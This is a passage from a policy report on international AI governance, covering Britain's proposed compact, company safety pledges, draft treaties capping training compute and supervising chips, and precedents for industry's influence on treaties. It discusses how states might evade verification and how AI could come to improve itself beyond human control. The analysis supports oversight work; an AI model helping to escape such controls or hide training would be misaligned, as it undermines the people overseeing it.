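They could also ask developers to report how much of their research is done by AI. Faisal cites OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Comparable figures from every developer would help governments see how quickly AI was taking over research from humans.

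**Openness about risks.** Developers should tell governments and the public what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly. Countries would need laws that set reporting deadlines and an agency to receive the reports. California normally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's new law will give them 72 hours.

Other governments could easily check whether a country had such a law, but not whether companies obeyed it. If one country recorded 40 incidents in a year and another recorded none, the second might have safer developers or more secretive ones. Reports from users, foreign victims and whistleblowers would help governments work out which.

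Independent experts should be able to check how AI developers manage risks. A state could give them a legal right to examine unreleased models, internal records and test results. This is probably the easiest guardrail to verify, because other governments could ask who examined which model, for how long, and whether the experts were free to publish their findings.

Britain has offered its institute's help to companies and other countries, but companies were slow to give the institute access after promising it at the Bletchley summit, and access is again voluntary under the new announcement. The United States and China would also be reluctant to let foreign inspectors examine their best models. Inspectors could reduce the risk of theft by running their tests on the developer's computers, without taking a copy of the model.

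The last guardrail, public benefit, aims both to build AI for science and medicine and to keep it out of the hands of "bad actors". The first aim is reasonable, but it would be hard to say when a state had breached it. To meet the second, a government could require developers to protect model weights, check customers who want access to dangerous capabilities, and block harmful requests. Testers could then measure how often they got past these safeguards.

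Models with openly published weights pose a harder problem, because a developer cannot take them back from someone who misuses them. The compact would have to say whether some models are too dangerous to publish this way. China might well object, since it has many open-model developers and has made open-source development an aim of the organisation it is founding in Shanghai.

Britain said its AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, but the announcement did not describe them. The standards could supply what the guardrails lack, such as a common definition of an incident or a minimum set of tests. They would remain a British proposal until other governments accepted them.

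Britain's proposed compact faces political obstacles. Stan reported that the United States, which held the G20 presidency in 2026, asked the group not to govern AI. That September, G20 ministers also issued a statement on national sovereignty, which a government that dislikes common rules could cite in Manchester. Britain could reply that all four guardrails leave enforcement to national governments, but it would still be asking those governments to explain their policies to one another.

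### What the companies promised

Before announcing the compact, Burnham spoke on 28 November to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind. He asked what their research was showing, how worried they were about the pace of progress, and what governments should do. He planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI in the following days. The calls gave the companies an early chance to influence the proposal, but the government's summary records only Burnham's questions, so it is unclear whether their answers changed it.

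Companies also had access to the leaders at the Washington summit. Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of SpaceX attended the state dinner, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The week before, OpenAI had called for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to create secure channels for sharing information about threats. OpenAI's proposal resembles the channel that the two governments announced, but Bessent had made the American proposal around the same time, and the executives' attendance at the dinner does not necessarily mean they shaped the agreement.

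A few days later, on 29 September, several companies made more detailed promises to the American government when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The commitments are voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

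Parts of the accord could be used in an international agreement, particularly those on independent checks. Its deadlines are clearer than anything in the Manchester proposal, and a US government that opposes global regulation has already accepted them. Each G20 government could ask its own developers to appoint a safety team and an auditor, then publish a list of those that had done so. Because each country would supervise its own companies, the US government would find it harder to call the plan global governance.

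But the January standards will have the same weakness as California's law if they let each company write the policy it is audited against. Auditors also need to be independent, since a company that hires its own auditor might replace a strict one with a more lenient one. An international agreement could address both problems by setting a common minimum standard and requiring auditors to report serious findings to a regulator.

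The accord would also have to reach beyond six American companies. China could seek similar commitments from Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have already signed Chinese safety commitments, but the two governments might not trust each other's auditors. The accord's published deadlines concern how companies organise their safety work, so a company could meet them and still automate the development of its next model.

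Companies signed another set of promises in December. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among those that endorsed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "human-centred" AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, drafted them after King Charles invited companies and others to a meeting in Scotland. The overlap with the signatories of other pledges suggests that leading companies are willing to make general promises to several hosts, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would accept an inspector with legal powers.

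### Whether a smaller coalition could begin

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China. The argument is strongest for the danger Burnham emphasised, that AI systems could begin to improve themselves. If they do, it will probably happen inside the leading companies, and only governments with authority over those companies can order them to stop.

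Competition makes it difficult for either country to act alone. When Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". An agreement that bound both countries would ease the competitive pressure, provided each could verify that the other was complying.

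The argument for a smaller coalition is that waiting for both the United States and China could mean waiting indefinitely. Burnham said the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. Britain, the EU, Canada, Japan and South Korea could agree on common tests and incident reports now, and invite others to join later. The G20 has also acted without Washington before, when leaders adopted a declaration at the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 despite an American boycott.

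Such a coalition would have some power over foreign companies because it could require independent testing before they sell in its markets. A developer earning $10 billion a year in coalition countries, for example, would almost certainly pay for a $50 million audit. But if the coalition demanded a six-month pause in automated research, the developer might give up those sales rather than fall behind its rivals. It could also keep its best model for internal use, where rules on selling AI might not apply.

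A coalition is therefore a reasonable way to start on testing and incident reporting, but a poor substitute for American and Chinese participation in limits on self-improving AI. It could make later agreement easier by showing which tests work and how much they cost, or harder if the United States saw the tests as a trade barrier or China saw the coalition as a club of American allies.

Britain's laws will affect how seriously others take its proposal. Britain plans to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This could prevent conflicting national rules. But Britain will be asking other countries for a power it has not created at home until Parliament gives the AI Security Institute a legal right to inspect models.

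## Draft treaties that would limit the most capable AI

Even if Britain's compact succeeded, companies could keep training more capable models as long as they reported the risks and let experts check them. Some researchers want treaties that could stop that training. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

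The draft has fifteen articles and defines superintelligence as any AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could reliably test a model for that ability, so the draft relies on training limits instead. If a developer exceeds those limits without authorisation, the parties must assume that the developer is trying to build superintelligence. No government has adopted the draft, and its authors accept that the political will does not yet exist.

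### Limits on training

Companies that set their own thresholds after the Seoul summit mostly based them on what a model can do. The draft uses training compute instead, because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. It has three limits:

- No one may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- No one may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. The weights of many such models are already public, so governments can't stop people from using them, but they can limit large improvements.
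- Any training above 10²² FLOP needs approval. The government concerned must report the plan in advance, with all the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must agree in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list.

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token shows which models these limits would affect. About two of the six process the text, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about

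6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is more than six times the draft's upper limit. Smaller models, or the same model trained on less text, would fall into other categories:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Status under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.5 trillion | 9 × 10²¹ | Allowed without approval |
| 7 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²³ | Needs approval and monitoring |
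| 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

A company that had trained the largest of these models before the treaty took effect could keep running it. The company could also train it further on up to about 240 billion tokens, but would need approval to go beyond about 24 billion.

The upper limit is strict. The 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP model would fall below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They set the limit below the level of the leading models at the time to leave a margin for better training methods, and they describe all their numbers as best guesses. The coalition's technical body could authorise larger training runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but the United States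 or China could veto this.

### Finding and supervising the chips

To enforce a compute limit, governments need to know who has enough chips to break it. The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Companies could still own their chips and use them remotely.

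Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, two years to reach 10²⁴, and more than 12 years to train the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could train it in about a week. The cut-off therefore exempts hobbyists while covering anyone who could realistically break the main limit.

Inspectors would also check how the chips were used, because the draft allows companies to run existing models but not to train large new ones. They could install cameras, measure power use and rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Training usually needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slower cables could make illegal training impractical. If inspectors could not verify how a facility was using its chips, the operator would have to switch them off.

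The coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them.

The draft's deadline for existing chips looks unrealistic. States would have 120 days to locate and move every group of chips above the cut-off, but Scher and colleagues' timetable allows two years to find the smallest groups. A government that followed the timetable would breach the treaty for most of that period. Staged deadlines, which they mention as an alternative, would solve this problem but give cheats more time to hide chips.

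### Research, inspections and who decides

The draft also restricts research that could make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, help people train models across scattered sites, or improve AI chips. States could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and would have to punish anyone who carried it out. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue if it did not improve AI's general abilities.

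Each state would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, and place auditors inside organisations that used to do AI research. The authors think this is manageable because they estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers.

Governments would also gather evidence themselves, using satellites and other intelligence sources. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and an offer of asylum, and confidentiality agreements could not bar them from speaking. A party that suspected a secret project could request a challenge inspection. If the request was approved, the suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours.

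That approval must come from the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council decides by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would still watch each other under the AI draft, but satellite images can't show what a computer is calculating. Adopting the chemical weapons rule would require a larger council, because a three-quarters vote means little with two members.

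### The precedents

Most of the draft's precedents come from arms control. Its basic bargain resembles that of the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which states accept inspections and share in the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Its precedent for a numerical limit is the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. States have also accepted limits below what they already had, as in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which required them to scrap dozens of large warships.

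Supervising factories and restricting knowledge also have precedents. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors monitor designated production sites for 13 years. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private researcher discovered it. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to avoid some especially dangerous genetic experiments.

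Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these cases show that similar measures are possible but not that they would work for AI. One particularly important difference is that a 150-kiloton limit allowed explosions of the same size in 1990 as in 1974, while a fixed compute limit would permit more capable models each year as training methods improved.

### Non-parties and withdrawal

States that joined could keep making and using AI chips under supervision. They could not normally sell chips or chip-making equipment to states that stayed out, so countries would have a strong commercial reason to join.

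If trade restrictions and other pressure failed, the draft would allow any party to take "protective actions" against a state developing superintelligence, whether or not that state had joined. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to explain its aims publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat was over. Other parties would promise not to retaliate.

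A party could leave with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests, a condition found in several arms control treaties. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. It would then face the same threat of force as any other non-party. These terms would make withdrawal much less useful to a government that wants to resume development, but they might also discourage cautious governments from joining.

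Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends requiring only four months' notice to withdraw, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre took about that long. If a country outside the treaty started building one, a party could leave in time to keep its lead. But the other parties would have less time to respond, and several might leave at once if they expected a race. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI.

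### Proposals that would let development continue

Other researchers have proposed treaties that would stop a model only if tests showed it was too dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers whose models exceeded a compute threshold would have to let public AI safety institutes examine the models during training. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make sure the developer paused. Auditors would also check the developer's security and management.

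Scholefield and colleagues let the institutes set the threshold. They found that other proposals ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. If the institutes chose 10²⁴, a company could still train the 70-billion-parameter model, but testers might examine it one-third and two-thirds of the way through training. If the second examination showed that the model substantially helped beginners grow a dangerous virus, training would stop until the company had dealt with the problem.

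This would preserve far more of AI's benefits than a ban, but it depends on tests that can miss dangers. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, and note that small changes to a question can alter a model's results considerably. The institutes could partly make up for this by requiring a safety case, in which the developer presents evidence that the risks are low enough. A developer that could not produce convincing evidence would have to wait, even if no test had found a danger.

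A looser plan comes from the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which proposes a platform under the United Nations and borrows from several other fields:

- From nuclear safety, it takes peer review and prompt reporting of accidents that could affect other countries.
- Aviation and shipping provide models for common technical standards and accident investigation.
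- The rules on epidemics suggest how countries could share warnings and respond to an emergency together.

Under the plan, states could gradually accept binding duties through conventions, but the plan is not itself a draft treaty. It has no compute threshold, and companies would not need international permission to train a large model. But it calls for a way to suspend "hazardous R&D" and halt dangerous deployments during a potential catastrophe. It doesn't specify who would decide this or on what evidence, so a government could not tell how much control it would be giving up.

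The three proposals would require quite different things of states and companies:

| Proposal | States' main duties | Companies' main duties | When development stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban large training runs, supervise chips, restrict research | Stay within the limits, put chips in supervised facilities, open planned runs to inspection | Before training, if a model would exceed the limit |
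| Scholefield and colleagues | Test large models and enforce pauses | Accept audits of models, security and management | When testers find an unacceptable risk |
| World Internet Conference | Pass AI laws, certify high-risk systems, accept international reviews | Assess and disclose risks, accept audits | During an emergency |

### Whether better algorithms would defeat a compute limit

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, developers could match the prohibited 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP model with 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year and 7 × 10²³ after two, when the new model would need only approval. After six years, a model that capable would take less than 10²² FLOP, and anyone with 16 H100s could train it in less than a week without approval.

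The coalition could lower its thresholds to keep up, and in an emergency the draft lets the head of the technical body lower them immediately for 30 days. But the chip limit would also have to fall. At the same rate, it would drop from 16 H100s to fewer than two after two years, and inspectors would soon have to supervise ordinary people's computers. The draft's authors want to restrict research because they consider such supervision undesirable and perhaps impossible.

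The compute limit will therefore work in the long run only if the research ban works too. Large research groups would be hard to hide, but a few people could test a new idea on a small number of chips. Existing AI models could also do some of the research. In August 2025, the authors thought those models probably could not speed up progress much, but they admitted that monitoring an existing model's activity is harder than detecting the training of a new one. Their assumption looks much weaker now that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. A treaty signed today would probably need rules on how companies may use the models they already have.

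Finke accepts that a compute limit would only slow progress. The delay could still be worthwhile if safety researchers used it well. Limits on what models can do would address the danger more directly, but governments would have to agree on how to measure abilities that developers have an incentive to understate.

### Whether verification would catch cheats

Large data centres are much easier to find than small ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with 10,000 H100s from their size, heat and electricity use. To find sites with fewer than 100 chips, inspectors would depend mostly on sales records, informers and investigations of smuggling.

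Chip smuggling is already a serious problem. The paper estimates that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have reached China illegally. One per cent of the lower figure, 1,000 chips, could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in 12 days, and 100 chips could do so in about four months.

A single hidden run of that size would not necessarily be a disaster, because the authors set the limit below the level they expected to be dangerous with 2025 methods. Someone trying to overtake the leading models would need many more chips for much longer, which would make discovery more likely. Verification therefore seems reasonably likely to catch a large secret project but unlikely to catch a small one. How much small projects matter again depends on whether algorithms improve.

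The milder treaty has a similar problem, because a developer that hides its chips can also avoid an audit. Scholefield and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify their customers and report large uses of computing power. Under this treaty, though, a developer caught hiding chips would have less to lose by admitting the project, since it could continue the work if the audit found the model safe.

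### Whether states would defect

A government could also break the treaty openly by expelling the inspectors and restarting training, since the draft would leave thousands of chips in working data centres. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in about 12 days, possibly before other governments had agreed on sanctions.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips, which would give the coalition years of warning, but decided that the benefits of using them were too great. They mention other safeguards, including switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's chips. The draft does not require these switches, which would make defection much harder but would also let a rival shut down hospitals' and banks' AI systems during an unrelated dispute.

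Without such controls, Finke expects a great power to comply mainly to protect its reputation. That concern would only weakly restrain a government that believes superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage. It would be a stronger restraint if leaders believed that nobody could control superintelligence, since building it first would then bring them no advantage. The draft therefore depends on the United States and China sharing a view of the danger that neither government has publicly adopted.

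### Whether the threat of force would make the world safer

The draft treaty includes the use of force because its authors believe a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. They cite the 2025 Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites among their precedents, and argue that a clear warning would make such attacks less likely to be needed.

States have attacked dangerous programmes before, but these precedents do not show that the attacks were lawful or successful in the long run. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not obviously one. The Charter also takes priority over other treaties, so the parties could not make an otherwise illegal strike lawful by agreeing to it.

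A country outside the treaty would not have promised not to retaliate. If it had nuclear weapons, a strike on one of its data centres could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty was meant to prevent. The Executive Council would review each attack, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A treaty could instead keep the trade restrictions and leave any use of force to the Security Council. This would be less likely to start a war, but any permanent member could veto action.

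### Whether the benefits would be worth giving up

During a long halt, people would go without whatever better general-purpose models might have done for medicine, science and the economy. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models and develop specialised ones, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the loss. They cite a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely an extremely bad outcome would be if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Of those who responded, 38% put the chance at 10% or more; most therefore gave a lower figure. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 10,000 could reasonably prefer the conditional treaty.

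Some researchers hope that more capable AI will help work out how to make AI safe, in which case a halt would delay the solution too. Those proposing the halt reply that early systems may be unable to do this work, and that people would have to trust them before knowing how to check whether they deserved it. These are good reasons not to depend on such help, but they don't show that it would be useless.

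The cost of a halt also depends on the rules for ending it. The draft treaty would last indefinitely and sets no test for lifting the limits, though its drafters suggest some, such as a years-long record of success in safety research. Since the Executive Council changes the treaty by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place after the danger had passed.

Finke proposes that the agreement expire after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. The expiry date makes a permanent halt less likely, but a government eager to resume development could reject every proposal and wait for the deadline. Companies might also stockpile chips in preparation.

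### What part companies would play

Under the superintelligence draft, companies are mainly regulated parties, though they also supply most of the technical information, including training code, chip sales records and descriptions of activity in their data centres. They have no vote on the thresholds or the list of approved techniques, but they have limited influence over the rules because they can ask the technical body to clarify or change what counts as restricted research.

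Companies would do more under the conditional treaty. Developers could present their own evidence of safety, cloud providers would check their customers, and private firms could do some of the audits. Scholefield and colleagues reserve the most sensitive tests for public institutes, partly because developers have a conflict of interest when they test their own products.

The World Internet Conference treats companies as participants in governance as well as parties to be regulated. Staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax are among the listed members and contributors to its plan. The plan warns that large technology companies could gain too much influence over public policy, but leaves open how to prevent this when the same companies help design the rules.

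Finke encourages frontier developers to turn their existing conditions for releasing a model into conditions for relaxing an international limit. These companies have relevant experience, but they would also benefit from an easy test. Finke expects them to put substantial effort into meeting any such condition, whatever its purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led public-private partnership for frontier AI, which would bring companies even closer to governments. A government in that partnership would have to enforce limits on a project in which it had a stake.

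## What companies have done in treaty negotiations, and what is known of their influence

Companies have commented on drafts, met officials or made promises in connection with most AI agreements since 2023, but there is little proof that they changed the texts. Their access to the people writing an agreement is fairly easy to document, and their preferences are often on record. To prove an effect, a researcher would have to show that the text would have been different if the company had said nothing. This is hard because governments often want the same thing for their own reasons, as they did with the Framework Convention's definition of AI.

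### Five ways to shape an agreement

A company can lobby its own government, observe the negotiations, advise officials, help write the technical standards that fill in a treaty's details, or make voluntary commitments that governments later copy. There are AI examples of all five, though not all of them concern a treaty:

| Channel | AI example | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying a government | Companies sought an antitrust exemption from the US government in 2026 | Access and a stated preference |
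| Observing negotiations | Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part in the Council of Europe's talks | Access and some stated preferences |
| Advising officials | The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind spoke to Burnham before he announced the Manchester Compact | Access |
| Writing standards | Companies took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models | Access and a disputed effect |
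| Making commitments | Seven companies' White House commitments preceded the G7 code | A probable effect |

Lobbying governments is probably the most important way companies influence a treaty, because only governments can agree on the final wording, but it is hard to trace. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about the exemption. It is much less clear what they asked governments to seek in the Council of Europe's talks.

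A treaty can require "appropriate" security and leave a technical body to define it, so whoever writes the standard decides much of what the duty means. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, say that the EU's code grew weaker at each stage of drafting, until its human rights protections became optional. This is consistent with corporate influence but does not establish who asked for each change.

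The best evidence of companies' influence is that the G7 code repeated much of the content of the White House commitments three months later. But the American government had a part in both, so the overlap may reflect its influence rather than the companies'.

Older treaties offer better evidence of what happens when governments work with an industry or keep it at a distance.

### Chemical weapons: rehearsing the inspections

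The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets international inspectors into private factories. Earlier arms control treaties had mostly covered weapons and sites that governments controlled. Inspecting only those would not have been enough for chemical weapons, because many of their ingredients also have ordinary uses. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, for instance, but it can also be turned into mustard gas.

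Preparation for the Chemical Weapons Convention took about two decades. According to Trapp's *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2012), Pugwash, an international movement of scientists, organised workshops from 1974 that included visits to chemical plants in West Germany, Sweden and the United States. There, negotiators and industry experts could discuss problems that were not yet ready for formal talks. The global chemical industry took an active part in the negotiations themselves from 1986, according to *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by NACWC, India's authority for the treaty. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry backed a worldwide ban on chemical weapons.

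Governments also tried out inspections before they agreed to them. A UN record of the 1991 talks lists reports on two joint practice inspections by Germany and Britain and a trial by New Zealand. The 1992 record lists an Australian trial and a survey of Australia's chemical industry. Once the treaty was in force, companies opened their plants to inspectors for training.

Trapp, who worked for the organisation that runs the inspections, considers industry's support critical to ratification in many countries. This is an insider's judgement, not a test of what would have happened without that support. But it is plausible, because the companies made little or no money from nerve gas and a ban would improve their reputation. They worried mainly that inspections would disrupt their work and expose trade secrets, so they had more to gain from improving the inspections than from fighting the treaty.

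The chemical industry continued to take positions on inspections after the treaty was negotiated. In 2008 its global association, the ICCA, praised the inspections as practical and flexible. Inspectors were by then visiting many more plants, including some that made chemicals not on the treaty's lists, and the association wanted them to keep to the treaty's specific mandate.

AI has the same mixture of civilian and dangerous uses, and private companies own most of the sites that inspectors would need to visit. Developers could host practice inspections now. A team might use a data centre's logs and electricity use to try to work out whether the company had trained a large model there, while the company checked that no secrets leaked. If the team failed, governments would learn this before they had agreed a treaty that relied on the method.

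The comparison with chemical companies is weaker for a treaty that limits AI training, because AI developers would have to give up their next model, while chemical companies gave up a product they hardly sold. AI developers are therefore much more likely to help design inspections that check safeguards against misuse than inspections that check whether training has halted.

### Ozone: a producer changes sides

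In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Scientists had first suggested in 1974 that CFCs damage the ozone layer. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how producers spent about a decade disputing the science and resisting regulation.

DuPont, the largest producer, broke with the rest of the industry in 1986 by supporting an international protocol on CFCs. The company acknowledged continuing scientific uncertainty but called it "prudent to limit" worldwide emissions. At that point it wanted a cap on growth. It did not decide to stop making CFCs until March 1988, six months after governments had concluded the Protocol, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

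Substitutes help to explain the change, but DuPont had already identified one, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. It also spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s. Customers had little reason to switch while CFCs remained legal and cheap.

The threat of regulation changed DuPont's commercial incentives. Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's money in the air* that international rules offered the company more profitable markets as its CFC business declined. They also give weight to the discovery of the ozone hole and the prospect of American regulation. CFCs brought in only 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987, so it could afford to lose them. Its motives remain disputed, partly because it gave different explanations to different audiences, as Smith (1998) points out.

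Companies gained more influence once the treaty existed, because governments relied on them to develop the substitutes. Some industry experts sat on the United Nations panels that advised governments on how quickly each use of CFCs could end. In 1991 the panels reported rapid progress, and the next year governments moved the deadline for most CFCs from 2000 to 1996.

Falkner's account also contains unusually good evidence that companies influenced a treaty. DuPont and the French company Elf Atochem had invested in HCFCs, which damage the ozone layer less than the CFCs they replaced. In 1995 an expert panel warned that ending the use of HCFCs by 2015 would be too expensive. Governments chose 2020, with ten more years for servicing existing equipment. Environmental groups complained that the decision reflected industry's needs.

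But companies did not always win. In 1990 governments added the solvent methyl chloroform to the chemicals controlled by the Montreal Protocol, despite the chemical industry's lobbying. Electronics firms had already found ways to clean their products without such chemicals, which made it hard for the producers to argue that a ban was impractical.

The Montreal Protocol has ended 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). It worked largely because some producers could profit from compliance, their rivals and customers had different interests, and governments tightened the rules as the technology improved.

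The interests of AI companies differ too. A developer with unusually good safeguards might welcome a rule that required them, while a chip maker would lose sales under a limit on training. Governments also depend on developers to tell them what is feasible. But nobody has a ready substitute for frontier models. The closest equivalent would be a reliable way to control very capable models. A developer could sell such a method or use it to keep operating under strict rules. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI also have much more to lose than DuPont did, because frontier AI is most of their business.

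### Tobacco: keeping the industry out

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control requires states to protect their health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law. The treaty defines that industry as manufacturers, importers and wholesale distributors, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*.

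The parties adopted guidelines in November 2008 on how to do this. They start from what Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *How to Protect Public Policy from the Tobacco Industry* calls a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. Officials should deal with tobacco companies only when necessary to regulate them, and do so openly. Governments should keep the industry's employees off their delegations to the treaty's meetings. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* asks for measures in every branch of government, so a finance ministry should be as careful as a health ministry.

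The guidelines are not part of the treaty, but the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Brief Summary of WHO FCTC Articles and Key Provisions* (2026) argues that parties must take them into account when deciding what the treaty requires. This is a campaign group's reading, though it fits the general rule that states must carry out treaties in good faith.

The results look mixed. A WHO handbook says that reports of the industry's tactics have increased since states agreed to the treaty, and that early national measures were mostly general principles. Companies kept trying to interfere despite the article, but the increase in reports could mean either that they interfered more or that officials had learned to recognise interference.

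Governments lose little by excluding tobacco companies, because they can raise taxes and ban advertisements without the industry's help, and no tobacco product is safe. But a regulator that refused to speak to AI developers would lose much of its evidence about unreleased models. Many ministries also buy AI, so they cannot avoid contact with suppliers.

Some of the rules would still work well for an AI treaty. A government could disclose its meetings with AI companies about the treaty, keep their employees off its delegation, and make experts withdraw from decisions that affect their shareholdings. It would first have to decide which organizations count as part of the AI industry. Frontier developers and chip makers clearly do, but a university laboratory with a corporate grant is a harder case.

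### Measuring AI companies' influence

Recent research covers companies' access and tactics much better than their effects. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined government consultations on AI in three countries. In Australia, firms sent 106 responses, or 23.7% of the total, and individuals sent 36%, but these figures do not show whose views officials adopted.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 American government requests for views about AI. For comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate that businesses did.

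These results fit poorly with the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information, at least in public comments. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did, so companies may leave detailed legal arguments to them.

Organisations of every kind also cited themselves. Thirty-eight commenters, only ten of them businesses, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, which had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

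The study left out comments under two pages, most of them from individuals, and in tests the extraction missed between 10% and 19% of citations. It would also miss unpublished findings that a company described without citing anything. Most importantly, the study could not test whether comments changed the rules, because many of the requests have not led to any rules.

Research on other American regulations is mixed on how much businesses influence them. Tran and colleagues cite work by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others which found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also describe Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it had made no related change to the binding text. An official's mention of a company's argument is therefore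 poor evidence that the argument succeeded.

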